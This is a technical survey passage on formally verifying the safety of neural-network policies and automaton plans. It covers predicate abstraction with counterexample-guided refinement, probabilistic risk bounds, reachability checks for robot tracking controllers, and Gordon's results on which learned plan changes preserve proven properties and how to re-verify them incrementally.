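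Suppose training has left one mistake in the network, so that it also lowers x when x and y are both 5, where waiting would have been safe. The mistake does no harm here, because every run from the start set has y = 2 and so never reaches that state. The verifier still finds a transition from A to B, because A contains that state. This gives a spurious path, which is an abstract path from a start state to an unsafe state that no real run follows. Such a path shows that the predicates are too coarse to prove the policy safe, but the policy may still be safe.

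### New predicates from counterexamples

In the 2022 work, people had to supply the predicates. A year later, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated this step by adapting a standard technique called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The verifier starts with no predicates and repeats the following cycle:

1. Search for an abstract path from a start state to an unsafe state. If there is none, report that the policy is safe.
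2. Take the actions along the path and ask the solver whether they could lead from a real start state to a real unsafe state, ignoring the policy. If they couldn't, add predicates for the condition that fails, and return to step 1.
3. If they could, the solver supplies a run. Compute the network's choice in each state of that run. If the network chooses every action in the run, report that the policy is unsafe.
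4. If the network chooses differently in some state s, find the state that justified this abstract transition, where the network does choose the action. Add predicates that separate s from that state, and return to step 1.

Step 2 deals with paths that are spurious because of the domain model. The new predicates have to track the failed condition through the earlier actions. For example, x < y is true after an action lowers x by 1 exactly when x − 1 < y was true before it, so the verifier adds both comparisons.

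Step 4 deals with paths that are spurious because of the network's choices, as in the example with the faulty state. In that example, step 2 finds a run that lowers x from 2 to 1 while y is 2. In step 3, the network waits when x and y are both 2, so the run isn't real. The search allowed this transition because the network lowers x when both are 5, so step 4 adds the predicates x < 5 and y < 5. All start states satisfy y < 5, and y never changes. The network never lowers x when x = y and y < 5, so the next search finds no path to an unsafe state and the proof is complete.

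Vinzent and colleagues call this "witness splitting". They also tried separating s from every other state, which in the example would add the four predicates x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3, y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 3. This alternative was often quicker on easy problems, but witness splitting solved three more problems in total.

Step 3 tests only one run, although other runs with the same actions may be real. Testing them all together would need a copy of the network for every action, as in bounded model checking. The cycle still always ends with a correct verdict. Each refinement separates at least two real states that shared an abstract state, and there are only finitely many real states. The cycle can still take a long time, since in the worst case every real state ends up in its own abstract state.

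### Results in 2022 and 2023

The 2022 experiments covered a racing car on a grid, stacks of six or eight blocks, the sliding-tile 8-puzzle, and a truck that must not be overloaded when it crosses a bridge. Moving a block or tile could fail. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each.

Z3, a general-purpose solver, was too slow for almost all of these problems. The verifier instead uses Marabou, a solver specialised for ReLU networks, which treats the variables as real numbers. In the two-variable example, Marabou would return x = 1.5, y = 1 for the safe policy, which is a false solution because x must be a whole number. The verifier then splits the query, here into x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2, and keeps splitting until it finds a whole-number solution or rules out every branch.

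With predicates chosen by hand, the method proved the policies for the block problems safe from the whole start set. In the 8-puzzle, it proved safety from 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states. On every problem except the racetrack, a program that listed every reachable state ran out of memory, and bounded model checking never got past seven steps. Vinzent and colleagues also found that verifying a policy can be quicker than verifying the domain model with no policy, because a policy visits far fewer states.

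The number of predicates made a large difference. With too few, each query covered a large region of states, which made the network hard to analyse, and with too many, there were too many abstract states. Automatic selection therefore mattered, and the 2023 version tested it on 27 policies of the same sizes, with 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each.

| Problem | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
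|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 blocks | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 blocks | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Truck and bridge | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Proof times ranged from nine seconds for four blocks and the smallest network to almost 12 hours for the 8-puzzle and the largest network. Retraining the network would invalidate even a 12-hour proof unless parts of it could be reused.

Vinzent and colleagues compared their verifier with nuXmv, an established model checker, by writing each network as constraints in nuXmv's input language. None of nuXmv's algorithms proved any policy safe, but they found all six unsafe policies. On three of these, nuXmv's fastest algorithm was about 10 to 20 times as fast as the new verifier with witness splitting. On the truck problems, the new verifier was at least 11 times as fast as nuXmv's fastest algorithm. All six failures were at most four steps long,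 so the tests don't show how well either tool finds failures deep in a run. nuXmv also isn't designed for networks, so the tests don't compare the new verifier with another that is.

A policy may also be judged safe only because it gets stuck early. The network can choose an action that is impossible in the current state, and the run then stops. The policies in the 2022 tests mostly chose possible actions, but the proof doesn't establish this. Restricting the network to possible actions would solve the problem but make the queries more complicated.

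### Bounding the probability of harm

If a block has even a tiny chance of slipping into an unsafe position, a worst-case verifier rejects the policy. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extend the method so that users can accept a limited risk. The domain model gives probabilities for the outcomes of each action. It may also leave some disturbances without a probability, and for these the verifier still assumes the worst. The policy is safe with respect to a limit p if

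for every start state and every choice of the disturbances without probabilities: Pr(the run reaches an unsafe state) ≤ p.

Setting p to 0 gives back the worst-case guarantee.

Finding a real counterexample is now more difficult, because a single path to an unsafe state may have a probability well below p. The verifier has to collect enough abstract paths that their probabilities sum to more than p. Suppose p is 0.3 and there are two such paths, each with probability 0.2. If one is possible only from x = 3 and the other only from x = 4, no single start state has a risk above 0.2, and the total of 0.4 is spurious. The verifier then adds predicates that separate the two start states. The paths may also share a start state in the domain model but not under the policy, which again requires analyzing the network.

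The verifier can search for the risk itself by raising and lowering p. The abstraction gives an upper bound, and paths confirmed as real give a lower bound. The search stops when the two are close enough. If time runs out first, the bounds found so far are still valid.

The experiments used new versions of the block, puzzle and truck problems in which chance could cause harm. For example, a truck carrying more than one package might drop one. The computation finished in 16 of 32 cases within the limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes. For one policy with two layers of 64 neurons, on a problem with four blocks, it put the worst-case risk between 17 and 19 per cent after about two hours. In ten of the unfinished cases, including all four with the truck, the bounds were 10 and 100 per cent, too wide to be of much use.

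The method did much better than existing tools for probabilistic models. Vinzent and colleagues ran five model checkers on the same problems, in several configurations. Only one configuration solved any of the problems, and it solved just one. Like nuXmv, these tools are not designed for neural networks.

The results don't yet show that the method can certify a low risk, because none of the tested policies had one. In all 32 cases the lower bound was about 10 per cent or more, and in ten of the 16 finished cases it was at least 95 per cent. Proving that a risk is below one in a million may be much harder, since the verifier would have to account for very unlikely paths. In eight of the tested cases it already had to collect more than 10,000 paths for a single counterexample, and six of those ran out of time or memory. Restricting the network to possible actions made this problem worse, and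 nine of the 13 cases with that restriction didn't finish.

### Bounding the motion of a robot

Policy predicate abstraction needs variables with finitely many values, but a real robot's position and speed vary continuously. For such systems, verifiers usually compute a region that contains every state the robot could be in at each step. The exact set of reachable states is too hard to compute, so they compute a larger set that is certain to contain it, called an over-approximation. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the exact set.

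The difficulty is to keep the computed set of states from growing so large that it proves nothing. Suppose a controller halves an error e at each step, so that the new error is e − e/2, and e starts between −1 and 1. After one step the true error lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but a verifier that bounds e and e/2 separately, ignoring that both depend on e, gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its bounds are about ±58, while the true error is below 0.001. Better tools preserve the connection between the two terms by bounding each output with linear functions of the inputs. But every ReLU neuron that may be either active or inactive adds some slack, so the bounds tend to get looser as the network grows.

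Generative motion planners are far beyond what these tools can analyse. They are networks, often with millions of parameters, that produce a path from inputs such as a camera image or an instruction in English. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, the planner produces a path, and a much smaller network, the tracking controller, steers the robot along it. The verifier holds the path fixed and analyses only the controller and the robot's motion.

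Let p₁, p₂, … be the points on the path, xₖ the robot's state at step k, and wₖ a disturbance of limited size. The controller π receives the differences between the robot's state and the next N points:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(pₖ₊₁ − xₖ, …, pₖ₊ₙ − xₖ), wₖ), with n = N.

The initial state may be anywhere in a small box. For each step, the verifier computes a box that contains all the states possible at that step. It treats all the steps as one long calculation to avoid adding a new error at each one. The path passes if every box lies inside the safe region and the last box also lies inside the goal.

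Most of the tested controllers had only two hidden layers of eight neurons. All the runs lasted 100 steps.

| Robot | Average or single computation time |
|---|---|
| Simulated wheeled robot | 101 seconds |
| Drone moving in a plane (6 state variables) | 123 seconds |
| Drone moving in three dimensions (12 state variables) | 36 minutes |

For the drones, 100 steps represent five seconds of flight. The proof doesn't cover anything after that, because the boxes are not an inductive invariant. It also covers only one path, so the paper builds a library of verified paths before the robot sets out. When the planner proposes a new path, the robot follows the most similar path in the library, so an unverified proposal never controls the robot directly.

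In one test, a general-purpose model for images and text proposed the paths. When the controller followed these proposals directly, only 16 per cent of 50 trials were safe. With the library, every run from the same initial states was safe, as the proof guarantees, because the library contains only paths that have passed verification. If the library contains no path similar to the planner's proposal, the robot may do something quite different.

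In another test, a drone had to pass an obstacle. A million random simulations produced only seven collisions, but the computed boxes overlapped the obstacle, so the verifier did not certify the path. The simulations proved that a collision was possible, which the overlap alone could not have done because the boxes are larger than the true reachable sets.

The paper also verifies controllers against a second neural network that has learned how the robot moves. The proof applies to the learned model, and to the real robot only if the model's errors stay within the permitted disturbances. In the trials, a real wheeled robot stayed inside the computed boxes.

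### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) compares three families of methods for learned robot policies. Methods that can prove more kinds of conditions can generally handle only smaller systems.

| Method | Conditions it can prove | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the world into finitely many abstract states | Nearly any condition in temporal logic | Needs a faithful finite model, and the number of abstract states explodes |
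| Compute reachable sets | Reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states, and in some versions more | Needs an accurate model, and the bounds become loose |
| Find a certificate function | Staying inside a safe region, or settling at a target | Proves few other conditions, and a learned function may be wrong |

A certificate function assigns a number to every state. For safety, the number must be negative throughout the start set and positive in every unsafe state, and no run may cross from negative to positive. The states with negative numbers then serve as an inductive invariant. Certificate methods scale best, partly because a neural network can learn the function from sampled runs without an explicit model. But a function that satisfies the conditions on the samples may violate them elsewhere. The neural safety filter from the first section was of this kind, and only 46.4 per cent of 1,000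 runs with it stayed safe. An SMT solver can check a learned function everywhere and return any violation for further training, but this again requires a model and analysing a network.

Some methods compute reachable sets by passing sets through the network. Manganaris and colleagues report successes for these methods mostly on small simulated systems, such as drones and simplified cars. An older method uses a grid of states to solve an equation for the game between the robot and the disturbances, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger systems, but the approximation must itself be verified before it can support a proof.

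Marzari and colleagues found no standard set of test problems for whole runs, so it is hard to say which method is best for them. The published results suggest that a full proof is realistic when the policy has tens or perhaps a few hundred neurons, the domain model is known and the safety condition is simple, though the proof may still take hours.

Some step-wise tools can describe the whole region of inputs where a policy goes wrong, which helps people decide where to retrain it. In a test on aircraft collision avoidance, computing this region exactly took 6,352 seconds, while approximate methods covered about 90 per cent of it in 0.3 to 13 seconds. The approximate methods are useful for finding mistakes, but they cannot prove a policy safe because they miss about 10 per cent of the region.

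Policies with memory are harder to verify. A recurrent network chooses its action from the current observation and an internal record of earlier ones. The verifier has to cover every record that can arise, but if it also includes records that can't, it finds failures that no real history could produce. Large robot policies are now often transformers or diffusion models, whose calculations don't divide neatly into active and inactive neurons. Researchers have begun to compute bounds for such networks, but both surveys treat verifying policies built from them as an open problem.

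## Learned plan changes that need no new proof

The longest proof for the 8-puzzle takes twelve hours, and a proof that slow is of little use to an agent that changes its plan during a mission, unless some changes leave the proof valid. *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (Gordon 1998) introduced the idea of learning steps that preserve a proven property. In a 2000 paper, Gordon sorted the possible changes to an automaton plan into kinds and asked which kinds always preserve the guarantee. An agent can adopt those changes immediately, however large its plan is.

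### The rovers and the lander as automata

An automaton plan consists of modes and edges that lead from one mode to another. Each edge has a condition, which is a set of joint actions. A joint action is one action from each agent in the same turn. In Gordon's example, the far rover can collect or deliver, the intermediary rover can receive or deliver, and the lander can transmit, pause or receive, so there are 12 joint actions.

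In each turn, every agent picks one of the actions its current mode allows, observes what the others did, and follows the edge whose condition contains the joint action. The plan lets the agent choose among the allowed actions, possibly using its sensors, so the proof has to cover every choice.

The lander's plan depends only on its own action and the intermediary rover's:

| Lander's mode | Lander's action | Next mode if the intermediary rover receives | Next mode if the intermediary rover delivers |
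|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSMITTING | transmit | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |
| TRANSMITTING | pause | PAUSING | TRANSMITTING |
| RECEIVING | receive | TRANSMITTING | RECEIVING |
| PAUSING | pause | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |

Gordon gives the following run of all three plans together.

| Turn | Far rover | Intermediary rover | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COLLECTING, collects | RECEIVING, receives | TRANSMITTING, transmits |
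| 2 | DELIVERING, delivers | RECEIVING, receives | RECEIVING, receives |
| 3 | DELIVERING, delivers | RECEIVING, receives | TRANSMITTING, transmits |
| 4 | DELIVERING, delivers | DELIVERING, delivers | RECEIVING, receives |

Gordon's invariance property, P1, is that the intermediary rover never delivers while the lander transmits. Her response property, P2, is that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. In this run, the intermediary rover switches to DELIVERING on the same turn that the lander switches to RECEIVING, so the delivery in turn 4 doesn't coincide with a transmission. Gordon used her model checker to confirm that the three plans together satisfy both properties.

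Write M(v, w) for the condition on the edge from mode v to mode w. If M(v, w) is empty, there is no edge. A plan S permits an infinite sequence of joint actions x₀, x₁, x₂, … if there are modes v₀, v₁, v₂, … such that v₀ is a starting mode and

xᵢ ∈ M(vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) for every i ≥ 0.

The set of all sequences that S permits is its language, L(S). The plan satisfies a property if every sequence in L(S) does.

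Gordon also assumes that plans are deterministic and complete. In a deterministic plan, no joint action appears on two edges out of the same mode. In a complete plan, the agent has a next mode for each action it may take, whatever the other agents do in that turn.

### The kinds of change

Gordon's agents learn by evolution. Once they are in the field, each one alters its plan by a single small mutation at a time. She builds all the mutations from four basic changes, where z is a non-empty set of joint actions:

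- **Delete** an edge, so that M(v, w) becomes empty.
- **Specialise** an edge by removing z from M(v, w), with something left over.
- **Add** an edge, so that M(v, w) goes from empty to z.
- **Generalise** an existing edge by adding z to M(v, w).

Many useful changes take two steps. A move removes z from the edge v₁ → v₂ and adds it to another edge out of the same mode, v₁ → v₃. The joint actions in z are still possible in v₁, but they now lead to v₃ instead of v₂. Gordon calls a move "stay" if the new edge leads back to v₁. This lets an agent remain in v₁ on joint actions that previously made it switch modes.

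An agent can also delete or add one of its own actions in a mode, which changes every edge that the action appears on. For example, the far rover can collect or deliver in COLLECTING. If it deletes the collect action from that mode, the edge from COLLECTING back to itself disappears and the edge to DELIVERING becomes more specialised.

The list does not include adding or removing a mode, because a mode without edges permits nothing. Only the edges and their conditions affect the properties.

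### Deleting and specialising

Deleting and specialising preserve every property in linear temporal logic. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any infinite sequence that the changed plan permits. It follows a path of edges from a starting mode.
2. The old plan had all of these edges, with at least the same joint actions on each. The old plan therefore permitted the sequence too.
3. The old plan satisfied the property, so every sequence it permitted satisfies the property, including this one.

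In symbols, if S′ is the changed plan, then L(S′) ⊆ L(S). The agent needs no new proof because the old proof covers everything it can do.

Deleting an edge preserves response properties, because any infinite sequence that remains was already in the old language, where every trigger was followed by its response. Gordon admits that this may not be obvious, since deleting an edge on the way from the trigger to the response might seem to prevent the response.

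The argument works only for properties that are true or false of each sequence on its own. "At every point, the rover can still get back to the lander" is a statement about which futures remain possible, so deleting an edge can make it false. Linear temporal logic can't express such statements.

Removing behaviours from a plan can also break a limit on the probability of disaster. Suppose a plan takes a harmless route nine times in ten, and otherwise a route with an even chance of disaster. The total risk is 5 per cent, but deleting the harmless route raises it to 50 per cent. A worst-case analysis of the choice of route would have given 50 per cent from the start, and the deletion would not have raised that figure. Gordon's method doesn't cover plans with probabilities.

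### Moving a condition

A move removes some sequences from the language and adds others, so the argument for deletion doesn't apply. Gordon shows that a move still preserves every invariance property if it makes no new mode or action reachable. This is always so when z goes to an edge that already exists, or back to v₁ itself:

1. Every edge in the changed plan either existed before or leads from v₁ to v₁. The agent therefore can't reach any mode that it couldn't reach before.
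2. In v₁, the possible joint actions are the same as before, because z has only changed edges. In all other modes nothing has changed.
3. Any joint action that can now occur could therefore occur under the old plan, and the old proof established that none of those is forbidden.

Step 1 fails if the move creates a new edge to another mode, because that mode may have been unreachable before. The verifier never had to examine an unreachable mode, so it may allow a forbidden action.

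Response properties can fail even when z goes to an existing edge. Gordon's counterexample has the property □(a → ◇d), which requires that every a is eventually followed by d. The agent first takes action b, which leads to STATE2. There it can repeat e and stay in STATE2, or take a and move to STATE3. Under the old plan, d always eventually follows a.

Now learning deletes the edge from STATE2 to STATE3 and moves a to the edge from STATE2 back to itself, so that this edge carries both e and a. The changed plan permits the sequence

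b, a, a, a, …

In this sequence the trigger occurs over and over, and d never occurs. The change has made no new mode or action reachable, so every invariance property still holds. But it has added a new endlessly repeating sequence, and Gordon proves more generally that no kind of change that can add such a sequence is safe for response properties. This includes all the two-step changes.

### Adding and generalising

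Adding or generalising an edge can break either kind of property, because the new joint actions may be forbidden. For example, suppose the lander learns that it may also transmit in RECEIVING, and that it then stays in that mode if the intermediary rover is delivering. In turn 4 of the run above, the intermediary rover delivers while the lander is in RECEIVING, so P1 fails if the lander transmits.

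The table gives the results. "Yes" means that the change always preserves a property the old plan satisfied.

| Change | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Either property, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or specialise an edge, or delete an action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move a condition to an existing edge, or "stay" | Yes | No | No |
| Move a condition to a new edge | No | No | No |
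| Add or generalise an edge, or add an action | No | No | No |

"One plan" covers both a single agent and a team that follows one joint plan and changes that plan directly. Gordon considers the "yes" for moves significant because many applications need only invariance properties.

A "no" means only that some changes of that kind break the property. A particular change may be harmless, but the agent has to re-verify to find out, which often requires checking only part of the plan.

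A change that looks like a single edit may consist of several moves. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Gordon, by then working under the name Diana Spears, described a lander that leaves TRANSMITTING only after rover R1 has received its data. When R1's radio fails, the lander replaces "R1" with "R2" in the condition. Suppose the lander keeps transmitting until the condition is met. Then the joint actions in which only R2 receives the data move from the edge that loops back to TRANSMITTING to the edge that leaves it, and those in which only R1 receives the data move the other way. Both edges existed before, so in a joint plan the change preserves every invariance property. It may break a response property, because if R2 never receives the data either, the lander transmits forever.

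### When several agents learn separately

If each agent has its own plan, the properties of the team depend on all the plans together. To verify them, one agent forms the combined plan, whose modes are combinations of the agents' modes. The condition on each combined edge is the intersection of the conditions on the separate edges:

M((v₁, v₂, v₃), (w₁, w₂, w₃)) = M₁(v₁, w₁) ∩ M₂(v₂, w₂) ∩ M₃(v₃, w₃)

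If one agent deletes or specialises an edge, one of the sets on the right shrinks, so the intersection shrinks or stays the same. The change can therefore only delete or specialise edges in the combined plan, and the guarantee still holds. Nobody has to form or search the combined plan again, and all the agents can keep deleting edges without consulting one another.

Generalising, by contrast, can create new combined edges. Suppose one agent's edge carries only d and another agent's edge carries only b. They share no joint action, so there is no combined edge. If learning generalises the first agent's edge to carry both b and d, the intersection becomes b and a combined edge appears. A change that makes no new mode reachable in the agent's own plan can therefore make new combinations of modes reachable, which is why moves to existing edges lose their guarantee.

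"Stay" fails for a similar reason, and the lander provides an example. Suppose the lander deletes its edge from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING and moves the condition to the edge from TRANSMITTING back to itself. It now remains in TRANSMITTING when it transmits and the intermediary rover receives. In the lander's own plan this makes no mode or action newly reachable. Gordon points out that the team can nevertheless reach a new combination of modes, and the plans show that this combination leads straight to a violation of P1:

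| Turn | Far rover | Intermediary rover | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COLLECTING, delivers | RECEIVING, receives | TRANSMITTING, transmits |
| 2 | DELIVERING, delivers | DELIVERING, delivers | TRANSMITTING, transmits |

Before the change, the lander would have been in RECEIVING in turn 2. Its plan had always allowed it to transmit during a delivery, as the first row of its table shows. P1 held only because the other plans never produced a delivery while the lander was in TRANSMITTING. The theorem about moves assumes the original plan satisfies the property, and the lander's plan alone never satisfied P1.

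A team can keep the guarantee for moves by sharing one joint plan. Gordon suggests that the agent with the most computing power should hold this plan, change it and send copies to the others. The team then needs reliable communication, and no agent can adapt on its own.

### Conditions on the world

The same problem arises for a single agent when the safety condition is about the state of the world. Gordon's properties are conditions on actions, but whether the robot in the corridor reaches cell 9 depends on the order of its actions, and a move changes that order.

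A robot starts on cell 0 of the corridor without gusts, with a two-mode plan. In OUT it advances and switches to BACK, and in BACK it retreats and switches to OUT, so it goes back and forth between cells 0 and 1. A "stay" change moves "advance" to the transition from OUT back to OUT. No new mode or action becomes reachable, so the theorem applies, and the robot takes no action it didn't take before. But it now advances every turn, and after nine turns it is over the edge.

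In effect, the world is another automaton that reacts to the agent's actions, and the safety condition applies to the agent and the world together. When a domain model is included, a move is therefore not guaranteed to preserve safety, even for a lone agent. Deletion is still guaranteed to preserve it, because every run of the robot in its corridor under the smaller plan was also a run under the larger one.

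Policies gain little from this. A policy gives exactly one action for each state, so deleting an action means adding another in its place, and the addition is not guaranteed to be safe. Retraining a neural network may replace the actions in a great many states at once.

### Plans that get stuck

The deletion theorem has a weakness because the definition of a property covers only infinite sequences. If a deletion leaves the agent in a mode where it can take no action, the run ends there, and the theorem does not apply to it.

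Gordon's counterexample automaton can show this as well. Suppose d is the only action possible in STATE3, and learning deletes it. An agent that takes b and then a is now stuck in STATE3, and d never follows. But the only infinite sequence left is b, e, e, e, …, which contains no a, so the plan still satisfies □(a → ◇d), as the theorem guarantees. If learning also deletes e, no infinite sequence remains, so the language is empty and the plan satisfies every property, including ones that contradict each other.

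Invariance properties on actions are less vulnerable to the agent getting stuck. If the old plan was complete and always left the agent some action, every finite run of the new plan is the beginning of an infinite run of the old one. That old run contained no forbidden action, so an agent that gets stuck hasn't done anything forbidden, though it may fail to do something it should.

With a condition on the world, getting stuck can be fatal, because the world keeps changing after the agent stops. In the corridor with one-cell gusts, the robot's only action on cell 8 is to retreat. If learning deletes that action, the modelled run ends on cell 8, and a verifier that checks only infinite runs finds no violation, even though the next gust blows the robot over the edge. The model therefore has to include standing still as an action. Replacing "retreat" with "stand still" then adds an action, so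 the plan needs a new proof, and that proof fails.

Gordon writes that the learner has to check that it hasn't produced a useless plan, meaning one with an empty language, and that efficient methods for this check were still in development. She also assumes that the learner keeps every plan complete, since an agent with an incomplete plan wouldn't know what to do in some circumstances. The check for an empty language is too weak on its own. Deleting d leaves b, e, e, e, … in the language, so the plan passes, but the agent can get stuck on its second action. The plan needs to be complete and to have at least one action in every mode.

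Because of this condition, the theorem covers fewer changes than it seems to. Suppose the lander only deletes its edge from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING. If it then transmits while the intermediary rover receives, it has no next mode. It can repair the gap by giving up transmitting in that mode, or by moving the deleted edge's condition to another edge, as in the "stay" change that broke P1. In a complete plan, the deletions that need no repair are essentially those that remove one of the agent's own actions from a mode, as in Gordon's motivating case, where a lander with a damaged transmitter deletes "transmit".

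An agent that relies on the theorem should therefore check several things besides the kind of change:

1. **The agent can always continue.** Every reachable mode must still allow at least one action, with a next mode for whatever the other agents do. Each agent can check this in its own plan. If all the separate plans pass, the combined plan can't get stuck either, because any choice of allowed actions gives every agent a next mode.
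2. **The starting modes are the same.** All the proofs assume this. Gordon imagines the intermediary rover stuck at the lander, with a temporary plan that keeps it in DELIVERING and also makes DELIVERING its starting mode. If the lander happens to be in TRANSMITTING, its plan allows it to transmit while the rover delivers, which breaks P1.
3. **The plan still does its job.** A plan can run forever, satisfy all its properties and achieve nothing.

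The damaged transmitter may be an example of the third problem. In Gordon's run, the intermediary rover starts to deliver only after a turn in which the lander transmits. If the rover responds to no other signal, a lander that never transmits never gets a delivery. The lander would cycle through TRANSMITTING, PAUSING and RECEIVING, taking the action "receive" every third turn without getting a delivery. P1 and P2 would both hold, but no sample would ever arrive. Checking that the trigger of P2 still occurs wouldn't reveal this, since the far rover would keep delivering. The team would need a further property, for example that the intermediary rover delivers again and again, and would have to re-verify it after the deletion.

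### Leaving choices open in the verified plan

Removing options from a verified plan is safe, so it helps to verify a plan that allows more than one action. Gordon's plans already leave the choice among allowed actions to criteria outside the automaton. A learner that changes only those criteria doesn't change the verified plan, so the plan needs no new proof.

In the corridor with one-cell gusts, an engineer could verify a looser plan than the original policy, in which the robot may advance or retreat on cells 0 to 6 and must retreat on cells 7 and 8. The proof uses the same inductive invariant, cells 0 to 8, and takes 32 small checks instead of 18. It covers all 128 policies that choose one of the allowed actions for each cell. The robot can switch freely among these policies, and only a change outside the looser plan, such as advancing from cell 7, needs a new proof.

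This works better for invariance than for response properties. The looser plan allows the robot to retreat forever, so it doesn't satisfy "the robot eventually reaches cell 5", although many of the policies within it do. An agent that must also reach a goal needs a separate proof of that for each policy it chooses. An agent also can't adapt indefinitely by deleting actions. That works when a transmitter breaks, but an agent in a new situation will often need an action that its verified plan doesn't contain.

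## Re-verifying only what a plan change affects

When an agent adds an action to its plan, it has to verify the plan again. Starting over would repeat a lot of work, because one change leaves most of the plan unchanged. Gordon developed algorithms that redo only the affected part of the check.

### Full verification

Gordon's program stores each agent's plan as a table with a row for each mode and a column for each joint action. Each entry gives the next mode, or 0 if the plan doesn't allow that joint action in that mode. The program builds a table for the combined plan from these tables. With three agents, 45 modes per agent and 12 joint actions, the combined table has 45³ × 12 entries, or about 1.1 million.

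To check an invariance property, the program runs a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up to try the next. The search begins at the starting modes and marks every combined mode it reaches. If any of these modes allows a forbidden joint action, the program reports an error. If it finds no error, the marked modes form an inductive invariant. In the worst case, the search takes time proportional to the size of the table.

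A response property takes more work to check, because the program has to look for a loop in which the response never happens. The program uses a small automaton for the negated property, which recognises runs that break the original property. For the property "whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives", this automaton enters a "bad" state when the far rover delivers and leaves it when the lander receives. The program combines the automaton with the plan as if it were another agent. A run that breaks the property ends in a cycle of bad states.

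To find such a cycle, the program nests one search inside another. The outer search looks for bad states the agents can reach. Each time it finds one, the inner search looks for a path from that state back to itself. If such a path exists, the agents can repeat it forever without giving the response. In the worst case, the program searches the whole combined table once in the outer search and once more for every bad state.

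Both methods are sound and complete for the property they are given, but Gordon's automaton for the response property checks only the first trigger in each run, which is weaker than checking the full property. The table format requires deterministic automata, and no finite deterministic automaton of this kind can recognise every violation of a response property. The check would therefore miss a plan in which the lander receives after the far rover's first delivery but never again.

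### Updating the combined plan

The incremental algorithms assume that learning has changed one entry in one agent's table, the entry that gives the next mode for a joint action a in a mode v. If the agents have separate plans, the program has to update the combined table before it can check anything. Only the entries in column a for combined modes that include v can change. With 45 modes per agent, that is 45² = 2,025 entries instead of 1.1 million.

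The result is identical to that of a full rebuild, so this shortcut can't introduce errors. But the work still grows exponentially with the number of agents, because v can occur together with every combination of the other agents' modes.

### Restarting the search at the change

Any new behaviour must use the altered entry, so the search can start from the combined modes containing v that the earlier verification reached. From each of these, it first follows only the joint action a, then continues as a full search would.

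For an invariance property, the program keeps the marks from the earlier search on all the other modes, so it doesn't search past a mode it has already checked. In effect, it repairs the old inductive invariant, which is a set of modes. If the altered entry leads to a mode outside that set, the program adds that mode and everything reachable from it, until nothing leads out of the set or it finds a forbidden action.

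This search is sound, and Gordon argues that it is also complete, but completeness depends on the marks being up to date. If an earlier deletion cut off part of the plan and nobody has run the full search since, the modes in that part are still marked. The program may then restart from one of them and report an error that can no longer happen.

For a response property, the program has to clear all the marks, because the order of events matters. A loop in which the lander never receives is harmless only if the agents enter it before any delivery. The restarted search is sound but not complete for the first-trigger property, because it can't determine whether a trigger it meets is the first one in the run. In Gordon's experimental setting, an error reported for a later trigger would still be a real violation of the full response property.

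In the worst case, the search takes as long as full verification. Suppose a plan contains a thousand unreachable emergency modes. One new edge can make them all reachable, and the search must then visit every one. For response properties, even a change that makes nothing new reachable may require searching the whole plan again. An earlier incremental model checker by Sokolsky and Smolka has the same limitation, as Gordon notes, though it did well in tests. An agent with a deadline therefore can't be sure that the restarted search will finish in time.

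### Testing only the new actions

The check can be much shorter if the change is a generalisation, which adds joint actions to an existing edge. Suppose the edge from mode v₁ to mode v₃ has the condition y, and learning adds the set z. Because the edge already existed, no new mode becomes reachable, and examining this edge is enough.

For an invariance property, the program accepts the change if the agents never reach v₁ or if z contains no forbidden action. This test is sound and complete, because only the actions in z can be new to the plan's runs.

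For a response property with trigger p and response q, the test depends on what was on the edge before:

- If every action in y is a response, the program accepts the change only if every action in z is also a response and none is a trigger.
- If some action in y is not a response, the program accepts the change only if z contains no trigger.

A substitution argument shows why this is sound. Replacing each new action in a run of the changed plan with an old action from the same edge gives a run of the old plan, in which a response follows every trigger. If y contains an action that is not a response, that action can be the replacement. The responses in the old run must then come from elsewhere, so they are also in the new run. If every action in y is a response, the old run may have depended on this edge for its response, so the new actions have to be responses too. In both cases, the new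 actions add no triggers.

Here |x| is the number of joint actions in a set x. The invariance test takes time proportional to |z| × |p|, where p is now the set of forbidden actions. The response test takes time proportional to |y| × |q| + |z| × (|p| + |q|). Neither running time depends on the number of modes.

For example, suppose a rover has four possible actions: collect, seal, deliver and discard. Its plan loops through three modes. The rover collects a sample in mode 1, seals it in mode 2, delivers it in mode 3 and returns to mode 1. The invariance property is that the rover never discards anything, and the response property is that a delivery eventually follows every collection. The table shows four possible additions. Each new action leads to the same next mode as the old one.

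| Learned addition | Invariance test | Response test | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard in mode 2 | reject | accept | The rover may discard a sample |
| Deliver in mode 2 | accept | accept | Neither property fails |
| Collect in mode 2 | accept | reject | Neither property fails |
| Seal in mode 3 | accept | reject | The rover may never deliver |

The response test wrongly rejects the third addition because it rejects every new trigger, regardless of what follows. A rover that collects twice still goes on to mode 3 and delivers.

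The test can also wrongly reject an action that is not a trigger. Suppose the plan had a fourth mode in which the rover always made a second delivery. Allowing the rover to seal in mode 3 would be harmless, but the test would still reject the change because the only old action on that edge is a response. The test also doesn't check whether the agents can reach the mode. Adding that check would remove some false rejections with almost no extra computation.

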